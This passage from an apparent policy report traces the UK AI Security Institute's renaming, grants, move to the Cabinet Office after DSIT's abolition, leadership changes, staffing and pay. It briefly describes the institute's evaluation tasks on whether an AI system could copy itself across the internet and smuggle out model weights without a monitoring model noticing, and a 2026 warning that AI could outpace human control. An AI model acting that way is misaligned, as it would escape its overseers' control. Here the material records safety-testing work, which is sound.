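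| Bias and unequal outcomes | Two studies published in February 2024; still in the August 2024 advert | Absent from the research areas in the 2025 agenda and the 2026 societal impacts advert | Dropped |
| New grant calls | Systemic safety: effects on sectors and society | Challenge Fund: misuse, critical systems, human oversight, alignment | Became more technical |

The "after" column draws mainly on the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, published in spring 2025. The institute kept all four technical areas after the change of name, and its work on autonomous systems had become more ambitious. Researchers had built 50 tasks to measure whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. One required the system to smuggle out a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned) without another model detecting it.

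The strongest evidence that the institute did not narrow its work to crime and defence is its alignment research, which would not have helped the Home Office catch criminals in 2025. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. In their 2025 agenda, the alignment researchers said their first aim was to ensure that AI systems stay honest even if they become far more capable than humans. They wanted mathematical proofs that a system would have a particular property once its training had settled into a stable state, and experiments to check whether real training reaches that state. They also planned a detailed argument for the safety of debate, the method Geoffrey Irving was known for before he joined the institute.

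The criminal misuse team, by contrast, took time to build. Its researchers first wrote requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a larger set, and put them to several models. Another language model graded each reply as a refusal, a reply of little substance or a substantial answer. The institute acknowledged that the test covered only single text exchanges and measured whether models complied, not whether their answers would help a criminal.

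The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* was still advertising for someone to lead the team. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) places that recruitment in July, five months after Kyle announced the team. He had presented child abuse images as a priority, but the spring agenda described them as an emerging area that researchers were exploring. In February 2026 the institute published a framework for evaluating AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime but listed it under societal resilience, so the new team may by then have become part of the wider research on society.

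The change is clearest in job adverts for the societal impacts team. In August 2024 the institute gave four examples of the team's subjects: trust in information, psychological wellbeing, cognitive wellbeing and unequal outcomes. The AI Security Institute's *Research Engineer* (2026), an advert that closed in June 2026, kept the first two but replaced the others with criminal activity and malicious social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access). Both lists give only examples, but the substitutions match what Kyle announced.

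Research on how AI affects people otherwise did well under the new name. A second advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Assistant* (2026), describes three recent projects: what the institute called the largest study yet of how persuasive conversational AI can be, a large study of whether people follow chatbots' personal advice, and a study that tracked over time how people form relationships with human-like AI. In April 2026 the institute published research on reducing sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers from the institute and Oxford published another study of persuasion in June.

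In 2023, researchers had asked whether a model gave rich and poor teenagers different career advice. In the 2025 agenda, they proposed instead to study whether people who took a model's advice on careers, health or relationships were better or worse off for it. The institute could still study the same conversations, but its published plans no longer included comparing how models treated people of different classes or sexes.

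### Grants before and after the renaming

The systemic safety grants show how a programme begun under the old name fared under the new one. At the Seoul summit, ministers announced up to £8.5 million for this research, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research* (2024). When applications opened that October, the scope was "deliberately broad". The AI Safety Institute's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* (2024) listed the economy, critical infrastructure, education, the media, law and health as areas it covered. The topics suggested in the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety* (2024) included misinformation and changes in the labour market, but not bias.

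More than 300 teams applied, and outside reviewers had shortlisted 82 of them by the time Kyle spoke in Munich. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* (2025), published that April, lists winning projects as varied as the original call, although the institute could have used the final selection to favour crime and defence. The projects included training for union members on the risks of AI at work, privacy problems with wearable devices, the use of AI in judicial decisions, and disinformation during security incidents, but no project title mentioned bias.

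The first fund created under the new name was more technical. On 5 March 2025 ministers launched a £5 million Challenge Fund, again with a limit of £200,000 per project. DSIT's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* (2025) invited research on preventing misuse, protecting critical systems, keeping autonomous systems under human oversight, and alignment. Hogarth said the fund would also help strengthen society against new threats, but research on how AI affects schools or newspapers fitted much more obviously into the October call.

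The institute had planned a second phase of systemic grants, with larger awards for the most promising ideas. DSIT did not present the Challenge Fund as that second phase. The change in grants therefore shifted the emphasis of new funding and left existing commitments in place.

### Was it wrong to drop bias?

The renaming drew criticism the same day. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* (2025) that ministers risked neglecting a range of harms they had promised to tackle through the renamed institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn public opinion against AI.

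Birtwistle's argument is hard for Kyle to dismiss because it starts from Kyle's own premise that people adopt AI only when they trust it. If so, a system that treats people unfairly threatens adoption as well as fairness. The alternatives Kyle named in his letter were also poor substitutes. Supporting projects that reduce bias is useful, but it is different from having government scientists test the most advanced models, sometimes before release, which the institute had the staff and access to do.

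Kyle replied, in effect, that the institute's staff are scientists and should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He had a point, since people disagree about which differences in treatment are unfair. But researchers did not have to settle that disagreement to run the career-advice test. They changed the parents' occupations and counted how often the recommendation changed. Ministers or regulators could then have decided what to do about the result. The institute already measures dangerous capabilities this way, leaving others to decide how to respond.

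Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the fact-checking organisation Full Fact, told The Independent that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, it would leave those decisions to the most powerful internet platforms. This is a weaker objection to the renaming itself, because DSIT's 2023 plans had included tools for examining training data only as a possibility, and the institute's published work before the change had concentrated on how finished models behave.

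Khlaaf (2025), chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the technology industry, welcomed the possibility that the UK institute would examine the risks of using frontier AI in defence. She feared that superficial checks made in the name of security would lead to unsafe systems being declared safe. AI Now's response did not mention bias. Khlaaf wanted evaluation kept separate from partnerships with industry, whereas Kyle had told the Munich conference that the UK institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with companies. His announcement also included an agreement on using AI in public services with Anthropic, one of the developers whose models the institute tests. Khlaaf's objection would have applied under either name, but closer work with the military made the consequences of a mistaken assessment more serious.

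However, the record largely supports the claim that the new name described work the institute was already doing. Four of the five research teams in the August 2024 advert dealt with weapons, cyber attack, safeguards or loss of control. The fifth, on societal impacts, had already turned towards psychology and beliefs. Hogarth went further in the press release, saying the institute had focused on security "from the start". That is an overstatement, because one of the two Bletchley demonstrations that the institute chose to summarise was about bias.

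MLex's *UK changes AI ‘Safety’ to ‘Security’ Institute with new cybercrime, CSAM remit* (2025) reported that the announcement broadened the institute's role to include fraud and child abuse, while The Independent reported a loss of focus on bias. Both were right about the remit. Kyle's promise that the work "won't change" is true only in the sense that he did not end any major research programme. It leaves out the team he was adding and understates the effect of formally excluding bias. After February 2025, a researcher at the institute who proposed a new study of biased advice would have been going against the minister's stated policy, whereas the earlier remit had allowed such a proposal.

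### Did Paris or Washington cause the change?

Kyle spoke in Munich three days after an international AI summit in Paris ended, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* (2025) noted. Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's main declaration. The government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address harder questions about national security.

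Kyle connected the two decisions in his interview with Brooksl, saying that the Paris text had not dealt with his national security concerns and that the government had set out its position on AI's opportunities, safety and security within a single week. This suggests that the same view of AI lay behind both decisions, not that Paris caused the renaming. A joint team with the Home Office would have been difficult to arrange in three days, so the plan probably predated the end of the summit. Ministers may still have chosen Munich so that they could follow their refusal in Paris with an announcement of their own.

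The evidence for American influence is circumstantial but harder to dismiss. Donald Trump had returned to the presidency on 20 January, and many Republicans regarded efforts to police bias and misinformation as censorship. This could explain why Kyle explicitly excluded freedom of speech, which the institute had not been studying. The exclusion did not change the institute's research, but it could reassure a government that suspected safety institutes of policing opinion. The institute had reason to want that, since its spring agenda listed the American government among the main audiences for its findings.

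But Kyle did not mention the new administration's views in the speech, the written statement or the letter, and no official has said on record that Washington asked for or prompted the change. Britain was not copying the United States either, because the American institute kept "safety" in its name until later in 2025. Pressure from Washington, or a wish to avoid it, could plausibly explain the timing and Kyle's wording. It cannot explain the institute's turn from bias to psychological effects, which was announced in February 2024, when Sunak was prime minister and Joe Biden was president.

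## What happened when its department was abolished in July 2026?

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026, with Labour still in power. According to Raconteur, on his first day he abolished DSIT, the department that had housed the institute from the start. The institute had been renamed seventeen months earlier.

The plan had leaked three days earlier, on 17 July, when the Financial Times reported that Burnham's advisers wanted to hand technology policy to a larger business department under Jonathan Reynolds, a former business secretary, according to ITPro's *UK tech trade associations hit out amidst reports DSIT could be scrapped*. The government instead divided DSIT's work among three departments. It announced on 21 July that AI policy and the institute would go to the Cabinet Office, according to MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps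 tech ministry* (2026), and published a more detailed fact sheet the next day. Science and innovation went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). Online safety, telecoms and the Government Digital Service, which builds online public services, went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

### Who answered for what, before and after

Until July, MPs could question one department about any of this. On 8 July, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, took 105 questions on the department's work from the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026). Four weeks later, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, had to write to three secretaries of state to find out what had happened to that work.

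The table follows the UK government fact sheet. Details on cyber-security come from SC Media UK, those on the Sovereign AI Fund from Raconteur, and those on Ofcom, the AI incubator and the business department's AI work from *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026).

| Responsibility | Before 20 July 2026 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The institute | DSIT: Kendall, with Kanishka Narayan as junior minister | Cabinet Office: Louise Haigh, with Narayan as AI minister |
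| Overall AI strategy | DSIT | AI Taskforce (2026), a new unit beside the prime minister |
| AI in the public sector | DSIT | Cabinet Office |
| AI preparedness, frontier and emerging technologies | DSIT | BIST: Reynolds |
| Science and innovation | DSIT | BIST |
| Sovereign AI Fund, £500 million for investment in British firms | DSIT | BIST and the Cabinet Office |
| Government Digital Service and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence | DSIT | DCMS: Lisa Nandy |
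| Telecoms and cyber-security policy | DSIT | DCMS |
| Online safety and oversight of Ofcom | DSIT, sharing Ofcom with the culture department | DCMS |

The fact sheet placed the institute in the Cabinet Office. Two days later, the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* placed it in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, a new body that combines Downing Street with the core of the Cabinet Office. The difference probably matters little in practice, since Haigh is minister for the Cabinet Office and works from the new body. By September, a Cabinet Office spokesperson was answering journalists' questions about the institute.

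Losing colleagues in the same department could matter more. In DSIT, the officials responsible for cyber-security policy, online safety and science worked for the same secretary of state as the institute's researchers. Those officials now work for Nandy or Reynolds. Ministers also did not say in the fact sheet who would run the public supercomputers, to which DSIT had promised the institute priority access.

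After the 2024 election, new ministers had to decide whether to keep what another party had built, but the department stayed in place. In 2026 the governing party stayed in power, but the prime minister abolished the department that paid the institute's staff and accounted for their spending. When a department is abolished, a team has to keep working while its senior managers, finance office and computer systems change, which can go badly even if every minister wants the team to succeed.

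The institute's survival in 2026 is weak evidence of agreement between the parties, because Labour had backed it since before the 2024 election. It is better evidence that the institute could function without DSIT. But the move was easier than it might have been, because the whole institute went to the Cabinet Office and kept the same AI minister and its chair, Ian Hogarth.

### Why did Burnham break up the department?

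The general argument for abolishing the department was that technology is part of every other policy area. Baroness Smith of Basildon, the leader of the House of Lords, told Parliament that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy", in a statement quoted by Penketh of BCS, the professional body for IT. On this view, science belongs with business policy, and online safety with media policy. Computer Weekly reported that when peers questioned the change in its first days, the minister who replied also defended it as a way to increase economic growth.

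That argument explains why ministers split up most of DSIT's work, but they moved AI strategy to the centre of government. They wrote in the fact sheet that getting the civil service to use AI was urgent, and that to achieve this "step change" the Cabinet Office would take over AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the institute.

This is an odd reason for moving the institute, which tests models for dangerous capabilities and gave up responsibility for the adoption of AI in public services in November 2023. It seems to have moved because the rest of AI policy was moving. Neither the fact sheet nor the press release contains a separate reason for putting model testing close to the prime minister.

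The AI Taskforce (2026) received much more attention. Its job is to direct the government's AI strategy, transform public services and increase growth. Ministers cited the Vaccine Taskforce as a model, as Sunak's government and Peter Kyle had done. The new unit's chair, Patrick Vallance, reports directly to Burnham, while the unit reports to Narayan and to Antonia Romeo, the cabinet secretary and Britain's most senior civil servant.

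The institute thus shares an office with a team that exists to spread the use of AI, as its first researchers did in 2023. The two are now separate organisations, which gives the institute some protection. But the same ministers oversee both, and they will have to decide what to do if the institute finds a serious fault in a system that the AI Taskforce wants departments to buy.

### The case against the change

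The Institute for Government published the fullest criticism, *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, in which Dunlop argued that DSIT had made sense because its ministers could consider AI alongside other new technologies, computing infrastructure and digital government. Narayan now had responsibilities in two departments, the Cabinet Office and BIST, and neither included the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also doubted that a place at the centre of government would bring more influence, because the digital service had struggled to change other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office. She called the reorganisation "a mistake" and urged Burnham to make responsibilities clearer.

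Other observers disagreed with her about both departments. Gavin Freeguard, a former programme director at the same think tank, told Ball that DSIT had suffered from low morale, perpetual restructuring and slow progress. Ball attributed the digital service's early success to the Cabinet Office's power over reluctant departments. Trendall (2026) reports in *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* that Onwurah's committee had similarly concluded before the break-up that the Cabinet Office should have housed the government's digital centre.

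This dispute is about a service that must persuade or compel other departments to change how they work. The institute needs less authority over departments and has more to gain from a prime minister who reads its advice.

Matt Clifford, Starmer's AI adviser and the writer of the 2025 action plan, objected while a merger with the business department was still a rumour. "This would be a big mistake," he wrote on X, because a reorganisation would occupy the most senior science and technology officials at a critical moment. The trade association techUK made the same complaint about the reported merger in an open letter on 19 July. It listed the institute, under its old name of AI Safety Institute, among the work that would lose momentum. Tim Flagg of UKAI, another trade association, also worried about distraction and delay, but he was more hopeful and suggested that AI might even gain from a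 place in the Cabinet Office.

Clifford chaired a public research funder, and Onwurah later asked the government how he could keep that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic, whose models the institute tests. His point about officials' time does not depend on these interests, and people without them also made it.

The warning most relevant to the institute came from Hogarth, its chair, who said that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, according to Raconteur. He had an obvious reason to protect his organisation, but he also knew how hard it had been to hire the staff. Laura Gilbert, who used to run data science in Downing Street, explained how such losses happen in comments to The Register about the Government Digital Service. When no one explains a change, she said, unhappy staff start looking for other jobs, and the best find one very quickly. The Russian trade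 site CNews relayed her remarks in *Британскую госслужбу цифровых услуг отфутболивают в третье по счету ведомство* (2026). The risk should be greater at the institute than at the digital service, because AI companies want the same people and pay far more than the civil service.

Estimates of the cost of reorganising government departments vary widely because they cover different things. Raconteur reported that the Institute for Government puts the initial cost of a new department at £15 million or more. Dunlop wrote that a reorganisation can cost hundreds of millions of pounds, including new IT, aligning civil servants' salaries and lost productivity. The higher figure is several times the AI Security Institute's annual budget of £66 million. Both are general estimates, and neither shows what Burnham's changes cost or how much of the disruption fell on the AI Security Institute. People in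 the industry expected the reorganisation to take about six months.

### Was there any disruption?

The rest of the former department was in confusion. *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (Markson, 2026) reported on 6 August that ministers had yet to announce their final portfolios or confirm a list, already in the press, of where each DSIT team would go. Onwurah said this concerned thousands of civil servants and asked for answers by 21 August. The three secretaries of state replied on 8 September, 18 days late, according to UK Parliament's record of the committee's work. The union Prospect was also seeking guarantees on job security and terms of employment. One consultant who works closely with the government told Ball that he did not expect to get any work done before September or October.

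The institute's staff knew by the second day which department they were joining, so they had less to worry about than many of their colleagues. No reports have emerged of researchers leaving because of the move, or of the institute delaying or abandoning a project. Onwurah's committee held a hearing on the reorganisation on 15 September, but none of the six witnesses came from the institute.

The best sign that work continued came in early September, about six weeks after the move. In LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, a Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. The spokesperson was responding to a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute, and so had good reason to mention a success. LBC does not connect Anthropic's decision with the reorganisation. The Astra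 test shows that the institute still had enough staff and equipment for such a test, and the trust of at least one leading company, but it doesn't show whether other work slowed down.

It may also be too early to judge. The nearest comparison is the Government Digital Service, which Starmer had moved the other way in July 2024. Two years later, Onwurah's committee found that delays caused by that move, combined with shifting priorities, had "hamstrung delivery" of the government's digital plans. Unlike the institute, the digital service was merged as well as moved, so its experience is a better guide to how slowly damage can appear than to how much to expect.

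### Did the institute gain standing?

The institute's formal gain in ministerial representation was modest. ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department* reported that Burnham had abolished the post of technology secretary. The institute therefore lost a cabinet minister who dealt with technology full time. Haigh, as First Secretary of State, is more senior than Kendall was, but is responsible for much more. Narayan attends Cabinet without being a full member. Burnham told the Commons in September that this had "lifted the level of the conversation" about AI in government.

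Ministers did not announce a direct line from the institute to the prime minister like the one they gave Vallance or the one the Foundation Model Taskforce had to Sunak in 2023.

By late November, though, Burnham was publicly relying on the institute's advice. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November about the growing risks (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The next day he quoted the letter to the Liaison Committee, the group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, and the institute published it at his request.

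In the letter, as reported in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that AI companies increasingly use their models to build the next ones. They thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement, had therefore "come a lot closer in recent months". They said techniques for keeping models safe had significant limitations, and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". They concluded that on the current course AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, with potentially serious harm.

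De Zoete and Burnikell wrote that they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". They described something that could happen if nothing changed, rather than forecasting that it would. The point about safety techniques is less speculative because it concerns existing evidence, and the institute has spent three years testing safeguards and finding ways round them. A reader could doubt that self-improving AI is close and still accept that no one has shown how to control it.

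Burnham read the words "highly uncertain" to the MPs but used stronger language himself, telling them that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office news story published that day, repeated the tipping point warning but left out the directors' statement of uncertainty.

The episode is good evidence that the prime minister took the institute seriously, but weaker evidence that he did so because it had moved to the Cabinet Office. Burnham told the committee it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since July. The week before, a cyber attack that he said AI had assisted had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind that weekend. He would probably have wanted the institute's advice wherever it sat, though having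 it in his own office made the advice easier to get.

### The cabinet committee and the G20

Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to make use of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. Cabinet committees are groups of ministers who make decisions for the whole government, so this one could settle disagreements among the three departments that inherited DSIT's work. That would address part of Dunlop's complaint about coordination. Downing Street did not say what role the institute would have. Its staff are officials and cannot be members, but they could give the committee evidence.

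Their role in Britain's foreign policy is more definite. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027. Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI at their summit that November, built on four principles:

- humans can control AI systems, tell when they are going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
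- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public good, and malicious people cannot get hold of it.

The institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered its expertise to other countries and to companies that want independent evaluations of their models. His autumn Budget set aside a combined £500 million for frontier AI testing and cyber defences.

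The third principle describes work the institute already does with companies that agree to it. If the G20 adopted the compact, other governments would need their own testers or would have to borrow Britain's, and they could model their methods on the institute's. The standards may also help show whether the institute's new position gives it influence over policy as well as the prime minister's attention.

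The main obstacle to a compact is the US government. Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. Several of the companies whose models the institute tests are American, and a compact without the United States would place them under no new international commitment to let anyone check their work.

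## Who stayed, who left, and what paid for them?

An organisation can lose the people who know how to do its work even when ministers keep its name, programmes and budget. When de Zoete and Burnikell wrote to Burnham in November 2026, neither had been a director of the institute for much more than three months. Adam Beaumont, who was director when Burnham abolished DSIT, had returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Jade Leung had given up her full-time post as chief technology officer.

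| Date | Chair | Director | Chief scientist | Chief technology officer | Research directors | May 2024 leaders still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Ian Hogarth | Ollie Ilott | none named | Jade Leung | Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield, Yarin Gal | 6 of 6 |
| December 2024 | Hogarth | Ilott | Irving | Leung | Summerfield; Gal uncertain | 5 or 6 of 6 |
| March 2025 | Hogarth | Ilott | Irving | Leung | Summerfield; Gal uncertain | 5 or 6 of 6 |
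| June 2026 | Hogarth | Adam Beaumont (interim) | Irving | Leung | Summerfield | 4 of 6 |
| December 2026 | Hogarth (presumed) | Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell | Irving (presumed) | no successor announced | Summerfield (presumed) | 4 of 6, with Leung as vice-chair |

Irving had become chief scientist by 3 October 2024, when the AI Security Institute published his post about why he joined. The June 2026 names come from the institute's *About*, which lists Summerfield as research director and does not mention Gal. Because Gal had kept his Oxford post, he could have stepped back at any point after May 2024 without looking for another job. The December 2026 entries for Hogarth, Irving and Summerfield are based on the assumption that they stayed on after the summer, since no announcement of a departure has emerged.

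The count starts with six people. If Gal had already left by December 2024, five remained (83 per cent). By June 2026 Ilott had also left, leaving four (67 per cent). The December 2026 figure is the same, but only because it includes Leung in her new role. Hogarth and Summerfield, a third of the original group, are the only two still in the jobs they held in May 2024.

None of the dated departures came soon after the 2024 election or the change of name. Ilott left in August 2025, thirteen months after Labour took office. The nearest thing to a clear-out came after the move to the Cabinet Office, when the director and the chief technology officer both changed within about ten weeks. Beaumont was an interim director whom ministers would have had to replace eventually, and the government attributed Leung's decision to personal circumstances. The reorganisation may still have affected when they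 went. Hogarth had warned that civil servants leave when departments are rearranged, but two changes are too few to show whether he was right.

### Leaving the institute without leaving government

Ilott's move was a promotion. His official biography, *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*, says he took charge of AI at DSIT in August 2025, with responsibilities that included AI opportunities and the institute he had just stopped running. THE AI's *Oliver Ilott, Director of UK’s AISI, Elected as Next Chair* reports that the international network of institutes chose him as its chair in July 2025, but the article misdates that year's Paris summit by three months, so its details need some caution.

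A year later Ilott became head of the AI Taskforce, Civil Service World reported in *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). He had spent more than two years building the institute and knows what its test results mean, which may help if the two organisations disagree about a system.

Beaumont, previously GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced Ilott in the second half of 2025 and stayed for less than a year before returning to the intelligence services. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* notes that he had worked in government since 2007. According to his official biography, *Interim Director*, he had also run an AI research laboratory and managed the response to major terrorist incidents. His appointment fitted the institute's new name. The director's job was held on an interim basis until August 2026, so the institute had no permanent director when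 its department disappeared.

Leung had been dividing her time for a year before she stepped back. In August 2025 Starmer made her his AI adviser, replacing Matt Clifford, who had left that June. She remained the institute's chief technology officer, splitting her week between it and Downing Street and reporting to both the prime minister and the technology secretary, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This put a senior member of the institute in the prime minister's office almost a year before Burnham moved the whole institute closer to him, but it also meant that its most senior technologist was working on other things. When she stepped down, Kanishka Narayan thanked her for an AI agreement with Ukraine and for setting up AI Growth Zones, areas the government has chosen to attract AI investment.

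On 23 September, the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would leave her full-time jobs as adviser to the prime minister and chief technology officer of the institute at the end of the month. She would become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce (2026), and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University. The government promised to appoint a new adviser to the prime minister "in due course" but did not name a new chief technology officer. The lack of a chief technology officer was the more serious gap because the institute's authority rests on its technical work.

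The two leaders who had clearly given up their May 2024 jobs by December 2026 both still worked for the government in some form. Counting Ilott and the four people still at the institute, five of the original six (83 per cent) remained in government. Someone who moves to another government office can still brief a successor and still answers to the same ministers, but is little help with day-to-day research, which needs people at the institute.

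### The new directors had been there at the start

De Zoete was new to the job but had helped to create the institute. According to his official biography, *Henry De Zoete*, he was Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's AI adviser in 2023 and 2024 and led the work that set up the institute and the Bletchley summit. He was also one of Britain's two lead negotiators for the Seoul summit.

Henry de Zoete has an unusually political past for someone who now runs a team of civil servants. He was a special adviser to Michael Gove, the Conservative education secretary, from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. However, his job under Sunak was a civil service post, according to Trendall's *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (2026), so it did not have to end with Sunak's premiership. He still left in July 2024,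 the month Sunak lost the election, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. An adviser who depends on one prime minister's trust can be as exposed to an election as a political appointee, even in a civil service post.

De Zoete spent the next twenty months mostly at Oxford, and also sat on a health department working group on data and technology during Labour's first year. In March 2026 DSIT hired him as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. The department would not tell Trendall whether it had advertised the job or considered anyone else, and said only that it had followed civil service recruitment rules. Josh Simons, a Labour MP who had recently been a minister, publicly welcomed the appointment. Five months later, with Labour still in office, de Zoete became director of the institute.

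De Zoete has also invested in more than a hundred start-ups. Hogarth faced a similar conflict of interest in 2023 and agreed to sell his holdings in companies that built foundation models, which could mean giving up large gains. According to a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026, he had been an early backer of Anthropic, which was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023 and could soon be worth $900 billion. "I've got a mortgage, so it wasn't a trivial decision at all," he said. De Zoete's official biography does not say which companies he invested in or what he has done with his shares. If any of them build or sell advanced AI, the institute would need to deal with the conflict at least as clearly as Hogarth did.

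Burnikell is the better example of a permanent official who stayed throughout. According to his official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, he worked on COVID-19, supply chains and housing Ukrainian refugees before becoming head of safety in the Foundation Model Taskforce. He was later deputy director of the institute's research unit, where he led the technical research and evaluation teams. In August 2026 UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he would "join the organisation" as chief strategy officer, although he had been there from the beginning. By the end of November he had the title of director alongside de Zoete.

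Every leader listed for December 2026 had therefore worked on the institute's creation or joined it by February 2024, before Labour came to power. A count of the original six leaves out Burnikell, who was not senior enough to be in the May 2024 row, and de Zoete, who was working alongside the prime minister. The continuity came from promoting and rehiring a small group of people who already knew each other, which may make the group slower to notice its own mistakes.

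A slow reply to MPs was one of the few visible signs that the handover that summer was not entirely smooth. On 7 September Liam Byrne, chair of the Business and Trade Committee, complained to de Zoete that MPs had asked to meet the institute in July and had waited almost two months for a reply (Byrne (2026), *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The date the institute eventually offered fell in the recess for party conferences, when members would be away. The request had arrived just as the institute was losing its department and about to change its director. Byrne did not blame either event, and one slow reply could have many causes.

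### How many people work there?

| Date | Number | Whom it counts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | Frontier AI researchers in DSIT |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | 23 | Technical researchers |
| May 2024 | over 30 | Technical researchers |
| Year to March 2026 | over 100 | Technical staff |
| May 2026 | roughly 100 | "Employees", according to the New York Times |
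| October 2026 | over 100 | Technical staff |

The autumn 2023 number comes from a minister's written answer (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*) and fills a gap in Hogarth's early progress reports. The total for the year to March 2026 comes from DSIT's annual report (2026), which the department published six days before it ceased to exist.

The institute's technical staff had at least tripled in two years, with almost all of the growth under Labour. These figures are less useful for judging the institute's total size because they exclude the policy, operations and strategy teams, so the New York Times's "roughly 100 employees" probably describes the technical staff alone. Public totals are also sometimes out of date. An AI Security Institute web page that listed posts up to February 2026 still gave the May 2024 figure of over 30 in its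 introduction.

In October 2026, three months after the move, the AI Security Institute still said it had "over 100" technical staff. That makes a large exodus unlikely, but the figure is too rough to rule out a small one. If the institute had 115 technical staff in March and 105 in October, "over 100" would have been correct both times.

None of these figures separates arrivals from departures, so they cannot show the turnover rate or whether departures rose after the election, the renaming or the break-up of DSIT. The institute could have grown from 30 people to 100 by hiring 75 and losing 5, or by hiring 110 and losing 40. The second case would mean a much less stable workplace, where researchers had to keep rebuilding their teams.

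There is almost as little evidence about how long people stay. Some staff described their time at the institute to the New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they expected to leave after a few years. Some also come on secondment, lent by another employer for a limited period. The institute's general advert for technical staff in August 2026 mentions secondments but does not give their typical length.

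Moves from AI companies to the institute are easier to trace than moves the other way, because recruiters have good reason to advertise the people they attract but little reason to count those who leave. Leung and Irving both came from AI companies, and an AI Security Institute advert from September 2026 mentions former Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind staff among its employees. Xander Davies, who leads a team that attacks models' safeguards, chose the institute over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard.

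Wallich, who worked on training at the institute before moving to Constellation, an AI safety research centre, described rigid promotion structures and slow security clearance as frustrations in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. He said slow clearance can stop experts who have not lived in Britain for long from sharing what they know in classified settings. He also thought that name-blind applications and standardised interview panels, which are meant to make hiring fair, can make it harder to spot people with rare technical skills. The complaint about clearance became more pressing as the institute worked more closely with defence and intelligence officials after its change of name.

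### How the institute pays its researchers

Civil service departments set a salary range for each grade, and an official normally gets a large rise only by being promoted. The institute must follow this system, but it adds a technical allowance to the salary of its researchers and engineers. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, the general advert from August 2026, lists total pay from £65,000 to £145,000. These jobs are also outside the usual pay framework for digital and data specialists because, according to the institute, they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

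The allowance makes up a large part of total pay. Someone at Level 7, the top advertised level, gets a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. Levels 6 and 7 have the same base salary but different allowances, so the institute can pay a particularly skilled researcher more without changing the salary attached to the job.

The arrangement has a drawback when civil service salaries rise. The earlier figures in this table come from the AI Security Institute's *Strategic Awareness* for Levels 6 and 7, its *Research Scientist* for Level 4, and an advert on Jobijoba for Level 3.

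| Level | Total pay at both dates | Earlier base salary | Base salary, August 2026 | Allowance, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 (April 2025) | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 (April 2026) | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
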